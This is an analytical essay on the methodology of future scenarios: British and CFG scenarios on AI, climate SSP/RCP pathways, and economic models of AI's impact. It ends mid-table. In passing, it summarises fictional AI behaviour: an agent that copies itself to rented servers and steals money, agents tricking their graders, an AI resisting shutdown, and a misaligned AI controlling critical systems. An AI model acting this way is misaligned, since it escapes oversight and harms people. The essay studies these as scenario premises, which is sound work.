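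Some hospitals and banks that refused to send their data to an AI company now run a model themselves. Most other businesses change little, because AI is already affordable in Slow Burn and they hold back mainly over its unreliability, their legal liability and public opposition. Few additional workers lose their jobs. Criminals remove the model's safeguards and attack more often, but security teams use the same model to find and fix weaknesses.

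Reasonable scores for this world would be 1 for capability, 5 for access, 3 for security, 2 for adoption, 1 for job displacement and 3 for cooperation. Open models would then account for about half of the difference in security and adoption, and almost none of the difference in job displacement. The rest would come from the conflict, public opinion, or an interaction between one of these and the open models. Another writer might choose different scores, but the disagreement would be about the effects of a single event.

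This version is coherent because it includes the consequences of open models. A stricter version would raise access to 5 and keep all the other Slow Burn scores, which is harder to believe. Security could stay at 4 only if defenses improved enough to make up for the lost safeguards, and better defenses would be a second change. Even the looser version has a weak point in China, whose companies already benefit from price competition in Slow Burn. A free American model might help or undercut them, and the writer would have to decide which.

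One more scenario would show whether the factors interact by keeping Open Frontier's conflict but leaving closed models well ahead. Scarce chips would make the best AI expensive, so adoption and layoffs would probably fall, while states would keep attacking one another with their own models.

### Why capable AI is always popular

No scenario in the 2026 edition combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would get more use, because greater reliability brings more uses and more trust. It adds that adoption could lag behind capability if few people had access to the best AI, or if legal and cultural barriers remained high. Fewer people would then lose their jobs.

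This assumption makes it hard to tell why job displacement rises from 1 in Slow Burn to 5 in Take-Off. AI is far more capable in Take-Off, but businesses also use it much more. A labor ministry would want to know which matters more, since it can discourage companies from replacing staff but can't do much about the pace of research in California.

A scenario with capability at 5 and adoption at 1 would help, if it explained why companies didn't use AI that outperformed their experts. The Office expects early adopters to outcompete the rest, and some to accept legal risks to do so, so distrust alone probably wouldn't be enough of an explanation. In Take-Off, the American government at first keeps the leading systems to itself, gives its closest allies limited access several months later, and lets the public use them several months after that. If it never released them, that would explain low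 adoption better, because businesses couldn't adopt the systems even if they wanted to.

### Leaving out British policy

Both editions leave out new UK government policies, an approach the first calls "policy off." The Government Office for Science considers it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so the scenarios are reference cases, like the peaceful Britain that Winter used to count the war's victims. They are meant to let officials add a policy and see what it changes.

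The British scenarios are most useful for studying causes when each serves as the baseline for its own controlled comparison, because the five worlds are too different to compare with one another. Suppose a department proposes free security checks for small businesses. Officials imagine Open Frontier in 2030 with and without the checks, keeping everything else the same unless the checks affect it. They then do the same for the other four scenarios. The checks might prevent many attacks in Open Frontier but achieve little in Take-Off, where a misaligned AI already controls critical systems.

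This works only if the policy is absent from the baseline, which isn't always true. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes nations, one of which is the UK, agree on shared safety standards. Britain has apparently already promoted such standards in this scenario, so a team that wanted to test whether it should do so would first have to write a version without the agreement. The security score might not be as high in that version.

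Leaving out policy also shaped the first edition's choice of scenarios. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, so the Office excluded largely benign scenarios. That is sensible for a stress test, but it means the gloom of the five scenarios is not evidence that government action is needed.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the second edition differently. It wanted to know how the health system would use highly capable AI, so it took such AI as given and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This removes the two low-capability worlds, but capability still varies, since Take-Off scores 5 and the other two score 3. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but differ on the other five axes, so if patients fare worse in one of them, the department still can't tell which difference is responsible.

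### Nine parameters and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations developed *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* between August 2024 and April 2025. As CFG explains in its account of the method, the team first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible:

- AI agents that can do useful work by themselves
- AI that makes AI research at least three times as fast
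- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of alignment that still works on AI too advanced for humans to check
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all the others
- powerful open-weight models
- an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments
- a binding international agreement that restricts advanced AI

Possible Futures sets aside factors that mainly act through its chosen nine, such as public backlash, and factors that mainly result from them. Job loss is in the second group because it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. AI 2030 instead gives job displacement its own axis. The Possible Futures approach is better for explaining why outcomes differ, because a writer has to derive job losses from something else in the story. The AI 2030 approach makes it easier to imagine two worlds with equally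 capable AI and very different labor markets, which is what an employment ministry needs.

Treating the nine factors as yes-or-no questions gives 512 combinations, and CFG removed many of them by checking pairs and triplets. For example, it ruled out a race between governments without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become urgent enough for national security. That judgment alone removes 128 combinations, and it implies that the factors aren't fully independent.

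Triplets can reveal conflicts that pairs miss. One developer can be a year ahead of everyone while the United States and China are nearly level, if the leader is an international consortium. Without an international agreement, CFG assumes there would be no such consortium, so the three conditions can't all hold. Any two of them can. (A Chinese company with a year's lead would be an exception, if being behind counts as a narrow American lead.)

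CFG also left out the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the number of scenarios had to stay small. Both teams therefore gave little space to the scenario that would best test whether open models are dangerous. CFG's final stories don't fully follow this exclusion. In one ending, people widely use open AI agents that are only slightly inferior to the best closed ones, and no catastrophe follows.

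The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with a group of 20 experts. The group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and two people who later contributed to the second British edition. Similar events in these works are therefore weak evidence that the events are likely. For example, *AI 2027* and the British Take-Off scenario both include a leaked memo about a misaligned AI.

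### What each story assumes at the start

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios named Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ in whether automated research brings rapid progress and whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings, and CFG gives no probabilities for any of them. Some of the paired endings came from stories that had the same early years, so CFG gave them one opening and split them at a distinctive event. Arms Race has two endings because CFG had expected the race to end in open conflict, while some experts thought a long standoff was more plausible.

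Each scenario also comes with a published list of baseline assumptions, which tells readers what the story takes for granted.

| Scenario | Baseline assumptions | Paired endings |
|---|---|---|
| **Plateau** | More computing power brings little improvement; agents struggle with long tasks; adoption is gradual; funding dries up | *A bright winter*: modest, useful AI. *Decentralised mayhem*: a wave of automated cybercrime |
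| **Big AI** | Agents are capable but need supervision; computing power decides who leads; open models face restrictions; a few giants dominate | *The agent economy*: growth with some competition. *Silicon blackmail*: American companies cut off Europe |
| **Diplomacy** | AI speeds up its own improvement; alignment is hard; a crisis brings countries together; public concern drives governments to act | *Licensed utopia*: a treaty and safe AI. *Unstable pause*: trust erodes |

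The lists keep readers from mistaking a scenario's assumptions for its findings, which is a common error. In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, and within weeks AI safety rises to the top of diplomatic agendas. CFG assumed from the start that a crisis would have this effect, so the story isn't evidence that an AI accident would lead governments to cooperate. Big AI likewise isn't evidence that advanced AI concentrates power, because the dominance of a few companies is one of its premises.

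### One training run, two endings

The endings of Plateau follow the same events until mid-2027. AI companies have run out of good training data, and their agents learn to trick the software that grades them. A trade war and an economic downturn have made investors cautious. The leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with a new training method and five times the computing power used for any public model.

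In *A bright winter*, the new model is only slightly better. AI stocks collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep using the AI they have. Open models keep prices low. Cybercrime rises, and large companies and essential services adopt good defenses against it.

In *Decentralised mayhem*, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers and learn how the run worked. Four months later OmniAI, a company known for open models, has a similar agent. OmniAI hesitates, then publishes the model with new guardrails meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. In December a group of researchers breaks the guardrails without weakening the model. Hackers overwhelm small companies and local governments, and the United States, the EU and China eventually ban the open publication of large models.

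The shared past makes attribution easier. The trade war, the downturn and the shortage of data are the same in both, so they can't by themselves explain why the endings differ. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, by contrast, even the reasons for the slowdown differ. The branch point is also a good one because, as with the close vote in *AI 2027*, either result is believable without any change to earlier events.

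The two endings branch on how capable the best AI becomes. People use open models in both, and those models do little harm in the first. Comparing the endings therefore can't show that openness is to blame, though the name *Decentralised mayhem* suggests it is. If these stories are right, open models are dangerous only once they are capable enough, which is an interaction between openness and capability.

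A successful training run doesn't guarantee the disaster either. OmniAI could have kept its model private, or its guardrails could have held. Governments could have taken the warnings seriously, but in CFG they ignore the risk because they rely on open models for public services. A third ending, in which the run succeeds but OmniAI doesn't release the model, would show how much of the harm comes from the release. It would probably resemble Big AI, with capable agents controlled by a few companies.

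*Decentralised mayhem* also raises a question of cotenability, because it conflicts with two of Plateau's baseline assumptions, that more computing power brings little improvement and that agents can't handle long tasks. In this ending, a very large training run produces an agent that works reliably for long periods. The new training method partly explains this, but the ending still abandons half of the scenario's premises. The two endings are better understood as a world where AI plateaus and a world where it doesn't.

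Other pairs have less distinct branch points. In Big AI, both endings begin with American restrictions on open models. In *Silicon blackmail*, the restrictions apply abroad, which helps to explain why Europe falls behind. But in *The agent economy*, Europe also has a leading AI company that suddenly rivals the Americans. In Diplomacy, one ending has a breakthrough in detecting deceptive AI, while in the other, companies switch to AI whose reasoning nobody can read.

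When scenarios share a past, comparing them can also expose a weak explanation. In *Unstable pause*, CFG attributes slow alignment research partly to an agreement between the United States and China not to release their best models, since outside researchers can't study unreleased models. But the same agreement is in force at the start of *Licensed utopia*, where researchers solve the alignment problem within about a year and a half. The agreement alone therefore can't explain the difference, though it may do harm in combination with unreadable AI.

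### Covering many futures or isolating one cause

Any two of the five British scenarios differ on at least five of the six axes. This is expected, since experts were asked to vote for diversity, and it makes the set useful for planning. A health department that prepared for five scenarios differing only in access to open models would be unprepared for mass unemployment or a war over chips. If a plan works in all five actual scenarios, that is a good reason to adopt it, even though nobody knows which factor makes each world dangerous.

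The same five stories are a poor guide for a minister deciding whether to ban open models. That minister needs two worlds that are as similar as possible apart from the ban, and whether they resemble the most likely future matters less. A set that isolates causes also has a drawback. With five stories, a writer can have one baseline and four variants that each change one factor, but the variants will all stay close to the baseline. If the baseline turns out to be badly wrong, the whole set may become irrelevant.

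CFG's paired endings are a compromise between the two designs. The five different openings provide coverage, and the endings in each pair share a past, which at least rules out that past as the reason they differ. CFG could isolate causes better without writing more stories if each of its ten endings followed from one stated change at the branch point, and any other differences followed from that change. For example, OmniAI would make the same decision about publishing its model in both Plateau endings, unless the training run gave it a reason to choose differently.

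## Climate scenarios: separating society, policy and physical outcome

The five British AI scenarios cover many futures but can't be used to isolate one cause. Climate researchers wanted scenarios that could do both, so they built them from separate parts: how society develops, what governments do about emissions, and how the climate responds. A researcher can then keep one part the same and change another.

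The parts are harder to separate than this design suggests. One published comparison of the cost of limiting warming changes the society, the policy and the computer model all at once. A long dispute over a pathway called RCP8.5 shows that the wrong baseline can more than double the apparent progress against climate change.

### Five societies without climate change

*A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) proposed Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), each describing how population, wealth, technology and institutions might change over this century. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) gives the finished narratives and projections for five of them.

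| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting to warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSP1: sustainability** | Cleaner growth, less inequality, about 7 billion people in 2100 | Easier | Easier |
| **SSP2: middle of the road** | Past trends continue; population peaks at 9.4 billion | Medium | Medium |
| **SSP3: regional rivalry** | Nationalism, slow growth, 12.6 billion people in 2100 | Harder | Harder |
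| **SSP4: inequality** | A rich, high-technology elite and a poor majority | Easier | Harder |
| **SSP5: fossil-fueled development** | Very fast growth based on coal, oil and gas; about 7 billion people in 2100 | Harder | Easier |

The SSPs are reference cases because they leave out new climate policies and the effects of climate change itself. O'Neill and colleagues accept that such worlds may not be plausible, and explain that the omissions are deliberate. For example, an SSP describes wildlife as it would be without further warming, so that another researcher can add the warming and estimate the damage.

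In the two-axis matrix from scenario planning, the axes are causes, such as takeoff speed. O'Neill and colleagues instead used the outcomes they wanted to study, the difficulty of cutting emissions and the difficulty of adapting. They then looked for societies that would produce each combination. This guarantees a wide range of cases, but emissions are harder to cut in SSP5 than in SSP1 by design, so only the size of the difference is a finding.

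Each SSP also combines many assumptions. Moving from SSP1 to SSP3 adds more than 5 billion people and changes education, trade, diets and technology. Comparing the two can show how much society matters, but not which of these features is responsible for the difference.

### Connecting society to the climate

To run a climate model, researchers need to know what reached the atmosphere and how people used the land, but not why people burned coal. They summarize the result as radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it sends back to space, measured in watts per square meter.

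In a companion paper, Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014) combine the SSPs with four levels of forcing in 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5). Each level comes from a Representative Concentration Pathway (RCP), which describes how greenhouse gases build up over time. The lowest level is roughly consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. They assume that very different societies can produce the same forcing, so a researcher can in principle pair any SSP with any level.

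Reaching a low forcing level requires climate policy, and the SSPs contain none. In a third paper of the series, Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014) therefore add shared policy assumptions as a separate dimension. These specify, for instance, when countries start to cooperate and whether the rules cover forests. In Riahi and colleagues' version, all countries cooperate from 2020 in SSP1, whereas in SSP3 the poorer regions join only between 2030 and 2050.

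The policy assumptions therefore change with the society. Using the same policy in every SSP would be a cleaner experiment, but early worldwide cooperation could hardly coexist with hostile regional blocs. Riahi and colleagues also chose the policies partly to reinforce the differences in difficulty between the SSPs, which makes the societies look further apart than they would under a common policy.

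### What does it cost to limit warming?

The framework is a grid with societies as columns and forcing levels as rows. Moving down a column tightens the climate target for the same society, which gives the cost of mitigation (cutting emissions). Moving along a row changes the society under the same target. Researchers also use rows to study damage, because the same storm surge does more harm where houses are badly built, and the same heat wave kills more people in a city with many elderly residents.

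Riahi and colleagues filled in the grid using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together. They measured the difficulty of each target by the price emitters would have to pay per tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂). The table shows four of the five societies.

| | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forcing in 2100 with no new climate policy** | About 5 | About 6.5 | 7.2 | About 8.5 |
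| **Average carbon price to reach 2.6** | $9 | $10 | No model succeeded | $25 |
| **Model that produced the figures** | IMAGE | MESSAGE-GLOBIOM | AIM/CGE | REMIND-MAgPIE |

The prices look low because they are averages for 2010 to 2100, discounted at 5 percent a year, so a price of $100 in 2060 counts as only about $9. They are also prices per tonne, not the total cost to the economy, which some of the models could not calculate.

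The SSP2 column is a well-controlled comparison because the society and the model stay the same while a policy with an average price of $10 lowers the forcing from about 6.5 to 2.6. The energy system also changes a great deal, but the policy causes those changes. Across the SSPs, low-carbon sources supply about 60 percent of the world's energy in 2050 when the target is 2.6, compared with 17 percent in 2010.

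Comparisons along the row are less well controlled. The price is almost three times as high in SSP5 as in SSP1, but SSP5 also has later cooperation between countries, and its figure comes from a different model. For SSP2 alone, prices range from $10 to $110 across models, a much wider gap than the $16 between the SSP1 and SSP5 figures. Comparing SSPs within one model gives a better estimate of the effect of society, and three of the six models ran all five SSPs.

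### The cells that models could not fill

None of the models could reach the 2.6 target from SSP3. SSP3 starts with growing coal use, inefficient energy use and slow technological progress, and its poorer regions join the effort to cut emissions late. The result is an interaction between the society and the target, because models can reach 2.6 from other societies and weaker targets from SSP3.

Riahi and colleagues warn that a model's failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. A model may lack a technology that people would invent, or limit how fast a new one can spread. Conversely, a solution that works in a model may be politically out of reach. They treat the empty cell as a sign of higher risk.

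Empty cells can also distort the numbers in neighbouring cells. The model WITCH-GLOBIOM could not reach 2.6 from SSP5 either, so it contributes no price to that cell. The published prices for SSP5 come only from models that reached 2.6, so they probably understate how difficult it is to reach.

The grid also has a gap at the other end, where no scenario in the original set combines the most warming with the most vulnerable people. Only SSP5 reaches a forcing of 8.5 without climate policy, and it is a rich, well-educated world that can adapt easily. Riahi and colleagues suggest filling the gap with a version of SSP3 that has faster economic growth.

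The British and CFG teams ruled out combinations of AI outcomes in advance. The climate modelers tried the combination and reported that it failed, which gives readers more to examine.

### Why several models run the same scenario

Two teams using the same SSP can project different emissions because they interpret the story differently or their models work differently. For each SSP, Riahi and colleagues chose one model's version as the "marker" for general use. They stress that a marker is not a central estimate and recommend using as many versions as possible.

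Climate models are another source of disagreement, since they differ in how strongly the simulated Earth responds to greenhouse gases. Natural variability is a third, because even with the same model and emissions, slightly different starting conditions produce different sequences of hot and cool years.

In 2009 the climate scientists Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton worked out how much each source contributes to the spread of temperature projections. They used 15 climate models and three emission scenarios. The differences between the scenarios' average results gave the scenario part, and the differences between models under the same scenario gave the model part. Natural variability was the movement of each run around its own smooth trend. They expressed each part as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and added them:

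total variance = scenario + model + natural variability

Natural variability and differences between models account for most of the spread in global temperature projections for the first decade or two. By the end of the century, the choice of emission scenario matters most. Natural variability stays important for longer in a single region than in the global average.

The latest scenarios also differ little in warming at first and more later. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them through a simple climate model with 841 different settings. The world passes 2°C of warming in the 2040s if emissions are high and around 2050 if current policies continue. It passes 3°C in the 2080s with high emissions and around 2110 under current policies.

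The central estimates of warming by 2100 range from 1.6°C to 3.3°C across the seven scenarios, a spread of 1.7°C. Uncertainty about the climate's response is just as wide. With current policies alone, 90 percent of the results fall between 2.2°C and 3.9°C.

Adding the three variances assumes the sources are independent, which is only approximately true. In Hausfather's figures, the 90 percent range is 1.4°C wide in the lowest-emissions scenario and 1.8°C wide in the highest, because climate sensitivity has a larger effect on warming when there is more greenhouse gas in the air. The scenario variance also depends on which scenarios people include. The previous set ran from 1.5°C to 4.7°C, so emissions would have accounted for a larger share of the spread with the same climate models.

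Despite these limits, this method helps separate the effects of a scenario's assumptions from those of its author's views, which a single author's story can't do. Veld's readers, for example, can't tell how much of the ending comes from the close race and how much from Veld's optimism about alignment. If six writers had started from the same assumptions, readers could at least see how much the endings varied.

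### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In RCP8.5, the highest of the four original pathways, global CO₂ emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) says the scenario's designers meant it as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. But many people came to call it "business as usual," partly because the energy modelers who built it and the climate scientists who used it communicated badly.

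The phrase "business as usual" is ambiguous. PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021), a brief from a Canadian climate research center, uses it to mean a future with current policies and no significant further action. A baseline for measuring what those policies have achieved would have to exclude them.

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020).

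Defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that it had matched emissions well so far. Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions* quotes one who called it "a useful metric." It also quotes Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project, who says that the label once seemed accurate because China's coal use was rising rapidly, but that coal emissions had been falling since 2013. Even a good early match is weak support for a path to 2100, since scenarios with very different endings can begin almost identically.

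A better defense of RCP8.5 is that it serves as a stress test. Researchers need to know what severe warming would do, and severe warming doesn't require extreme emissions. Hausfather finds that current policies carry about a 3 percent chance of 4°C of warming by 2100 and a 25 percent chance by 2150. A study of a 4°C world is therefore useful even if nobody expects emissions to triple.

Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, had no objection to dropping the term "business as usual," but thought that doing so would not be very substantive. That may be true of research on physical processes. The label makes a large difference when someone uses RCP8.5 to measure progress, as Hausfather and colleagues show:

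| Baseline | Warming in 2100 | Difference from 2.8°C under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| **RCP8.5** | About 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| **Average of the published no-policy scenarios** | About 3.5°C | 0.7°C |

Compared with RCP8.5, the world appears to have avoided 1.7°C of warming, but about 1°C of that comes from using a worst case as the baseline. Similarly, the treaty in *AI 2040* appeared less beneficial when compared with domestic regulation instead of an unrestrained race.

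Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the true baseline. The published scenarios already include some of the fall in clean-energy prices since 2011, so 0.7°C may be slightly too low. That figure also combines the effects of policy and technology, which are hard to separate. Solar panels became cheap partly because American agencies paid for research, Germany and Japan subsidized early buyers, and China invested heavily in production.

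### The new scenarios and their high end

Climate modeling groups run a shared set of scenarios every six or seven years in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios for the next round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. These will inform a report by the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date of that report.

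The 2026 paper calls the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. The new set of scenarios no longer includes a world without climate policy. Its highest scenario, High, assumes that governments roll back existing policies and that the cost of clean technology falls more slowly. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor the reference case for the other scenarios. Medium keeps policies as they were in 2025 and serves as a benchmark, though it isn't meant to be the most likely future.

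High reaches 3.3°C in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5 in the same climate model. Some critics thought an earlier draft of High was still too extreme. AEI's *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* quotes the climate scientist Jean-François Lamarque, who found the draft's rising emissions hard to justify. The piece also objects to SSP3-7.0, an older scenario with similar forcing, for assuming nearly 13 billion people and five times as much coal. The final version of High emits about a quarter less CO₂ than SSP3-7.0 over the rest of the century.

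Several of the new scenarios share their early emissions and then separate, much like the endings of *AI 2027*.

| Scenario | Emissions | Society | Economic model | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | As high as plausible | SSP3 | GCAM | 3.3°C |
| **High-to-Low** | Like High until mid-century, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP5 | WITCH | 2.8°C |
| **Medium** | Policies frozen in 2025 | SSP2 | IMAGE | 2.9°C |
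| **Medium-to-Low** | Like Medium until 2040, then net zero CO₂ by 2100 | SSP2 | COFFEE | 2.3°C |

High and High-to-Low share an emissions path until the later cuts, so a climate scientist can attribute the difference of 0.5°C by 2100 to those cuts. The pair is less useful to an economist, because the two scenarios have different societies as well as different economic models. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose different societies because the divided world of SSP3 (High) would struggle to organize rapid worldwide cuts, while the rich and inventive world of SSP5 (High-to-Low) could manage them. Medium and Medium-to-Low are better matched, since both use SSP2, although their economic models still differ.

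The protocol encourages each group to run every scenario at least five times to separate natural variability from the effect of emissions. It also gives every scenario the same steady level of volcanic activity, so an eruption can't make one future look cooler than another.

### What AI scenario writers could borrow

The easiest practice to copy is to give several authors the same assumptions. Without reading one another's drafts, Kokotajlo, Veld and a critic from MIRI could each write five pages about a world with a close race and an AI that resists shutdown. If only Veld's version contained an aligned Elara-3, readers would know that the ending depended on the writer.

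Writers of AI scenarios could also label their baselines more carefully. *AI 2027* was faster than its authors' median forecasts, and RCP8.5 was higher than most no-policy scenarios, but the public often mistook both for the expected future. A companion story to *AI 2027* with a median date would have made this mistake less likely. Writers could report the scenarios they failed to write, too. If someone tried to write an ending in which OpenBrain slows down but alignment research fails, and found no way for humans to survive, that would be as informative as the empty cell for SSP3.

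The grid is harder to copy for AI because AI has no equivalent of radiative forcing. A tonne of CO₂ warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so climate modelers can largely ignore what kind of society produced a given level of forcing. The capability score in the British scenarios doesn't show whether the AI is aligned or who controls it, and the outcome depends on both.

Climate researchers can also describe a society first and add the warming later. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that this simplification matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. In AI stories, however, the effects on society drive the plot, so a version of Veld's world "without the effects of AI" would have no events left to compare.

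Agreement between AI models would also be weaker evidence than agreement between climate models. Hausfather's climate model matches past warming and the measured heat of the oceans, while the recent speed-up in AI research was very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. AI scenarios are more like the economic side of climate research, where modelers who made the same assumptions about society and used the same climate target still produced carbon prices that differed elevenfold.

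## Economic scenarios for 2030: dividing a difference among parameters

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model of the American economy for all its scenarios, whereas climate researchers run the same scenario through several models. Only some of the model's parameters change between scenarios, so any difference in the results for 2030 must come from those parameters.

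In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. Readers will want to know how much of the difference between scenarios comes from more capable AI and how much from wider use of it. They can calculate this by hand for productivity, but two careful readers can get answers that differ eightfold.

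### The economy without AI

The baseline is an economy that grows as if AI had no effect after 2024, the last year before large language models became widely used. Its GDP grows by 2 percent a year, its unemployment rate stays at 3.8 percent, and its workers receive 60 percent of all income. This baseline is false, since businesses already use AI.

The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62 percent, and those in all other occupations. AI affects tasks only in the cognitive occupations. As AI takes over some of those tasks, companies need fewer cognitive workers, and people who lose their jobs have to look for other work, for example as electricians. The search takes time, so unemployment rises. Growth increases the demand for workers in the other occupations, and their pay goes up.

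| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth per year** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Workers' share of income** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Cognitive wage, compared with no AI** | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Other wages, compared with no AI** | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
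| **Unemployment rate** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Co-author Peter McCrory calls them "not predetermined" in the Axios article *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

Korinek's earlier scenarios varied when transformative AI arrives. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he describes comparing business as usual with two scenarios, one in which it arrives in 5 years and one in which it arrives in 20. The new scenarios all end in 2030 and differ in how far AI has advanced by then and how hard it is on workers.

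### Seven numbers that differ

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which hosts an interactive version of the model, explains tasks with the example of a nurse. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help draft discharge instructions and may chart vital signs by itself.

Three numbers describe the pace of AI. The affected tasks, *m*, are the share of the economy's work that AI affects, which includes charting but not bathing. Diffusion, *d*, is the share of occasions on which people use AI for an affected task. The gain per task, *a*, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI raises productivity on those occasions. A gain of 0.30 makes the work 35 percent more productive, and 0.80 more than doubles its productivity. Multiplying *m* by *d* gives the share of the economy's work that AI performs, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme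 one.

Four more numbers describe how much a given amount of AI disrupts work:

| Parameter | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affected tasks (*m*)** | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Assumed for 2030; 0.14 in mid-2026, from data on Claude use |
| **Diffusion (*d*)** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Assumed for 2030; 0.10 in mid-2026, a judgment based on business surveys |
| **Gain per task (*a*)** | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Assumed, starting from the results of trials |
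| **Automation share:** how often AI does the task alone | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Assumed; the lowest value resembles current chatbot use |
| **Reinstatement:** new human tasks per automated task | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | Assumed; the highest value resembles recent decades |
| **Search discount:** how well a job search works outside one's old group, compared with inside it | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 | Highest value estimated from employment data; the others assumed |
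| **Posting speed:** share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Assumed |

Assumptions therefore determine the scenarios' outcomes, since measurements mostly describe the starting values. Even the starting values involve judgment. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but only for a few tasks and some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues set diffusion at 10 percent.

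Other numbers are the same in all three scenarios. Some, such as the normal unemployment rate and the size of the two groups of workers, come from data. Others, including how easily the economy can add capital and how quickly cognitive wages adjust, are choices within a wide range of evidence.

The scenarios differ in their assumptions about the present as well as the future. In mid-2026, they have the same affected tasks and diffusion, but the gain per task is already 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.45 in the extreme one. This difference has little effect at first, because AI performs only 1.4 percent of the economy's work then, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027.

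### Changing one factor at a time

The three pace parameters determine how much AI raises total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital. The increase is approximately 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*, where 0.6 is labor's share of income. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.032, close to the model's exact solution of 0.029.

The attribution below is this reference's own calculation and relies on that approximation. It leaves out the factor of 0.6 that is the same in every scenario, since it can't affect the shares. The product *m* × *d* × *a* is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012 in the modest case and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.240 in the extreme case, a gap of 0.228.

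An analyst can start from the modest case and raise each factor to its extreme value while leaving the other two unchanged, or start from the extreme case and lower each factor to its modest value in the same way.

| Factor changed alone | Added to the modest case | Removed from the extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected tasks** | 0.018 | 0.144 |
| **Diffusion** | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| **Gain per task** | 0.020 | 0.150 |
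| **Sum** | 0.062 | 0.454 |
| **Sum as a share of the gap** | 27% | 199% |

Both readers applied the Method of Difference correctly. The first may conclude that no factor matters much, because the largest accounts for only a tenth of the gap. The second finds that each factor accounts for about two-thirds of it.

The two results differ because the factors multiply, so making AI capable of more kinds of work adds little if few people use it and it saves them little time. Raising *m* from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.3 × *d* × *a*. This is 0.018 in the modest case, where *d* × *a* is 0.06, and eight times as much, 0.144, in the extreme case, where *d* × *a* is 0.48.

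The three factors account for 0.062 of the gap when each changes alone. Another 0.106 appears only when two of them change together, and the last 0.060 only when all three do. Interactions therefore make up 73 percent of the gap. Changing one factor at a time from the modest case leaves them out. Doing the same from the extreme case counts them more than once, because undoing any factor removes every interaction it takes part in. The sum reaches 0.454 because each pairwise interaction is counted twice and the three-way interaction three times.

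The same problem arose with Veld's four possible worlds, which involved only two changes. Filling in the missing worlds there required writing new stories, whereas here we can calculate them by multiplication alone.

### Averaging over every order

If the factors change one after another until all three have changed, their contributions add up to exactly 0.228. But the result depends on the order, because a factor contributes more if the others have already risen. There are six possible orders:

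| Order of change | Affected tasks | Diffusion | Gain per task |
|---|---|---|---|
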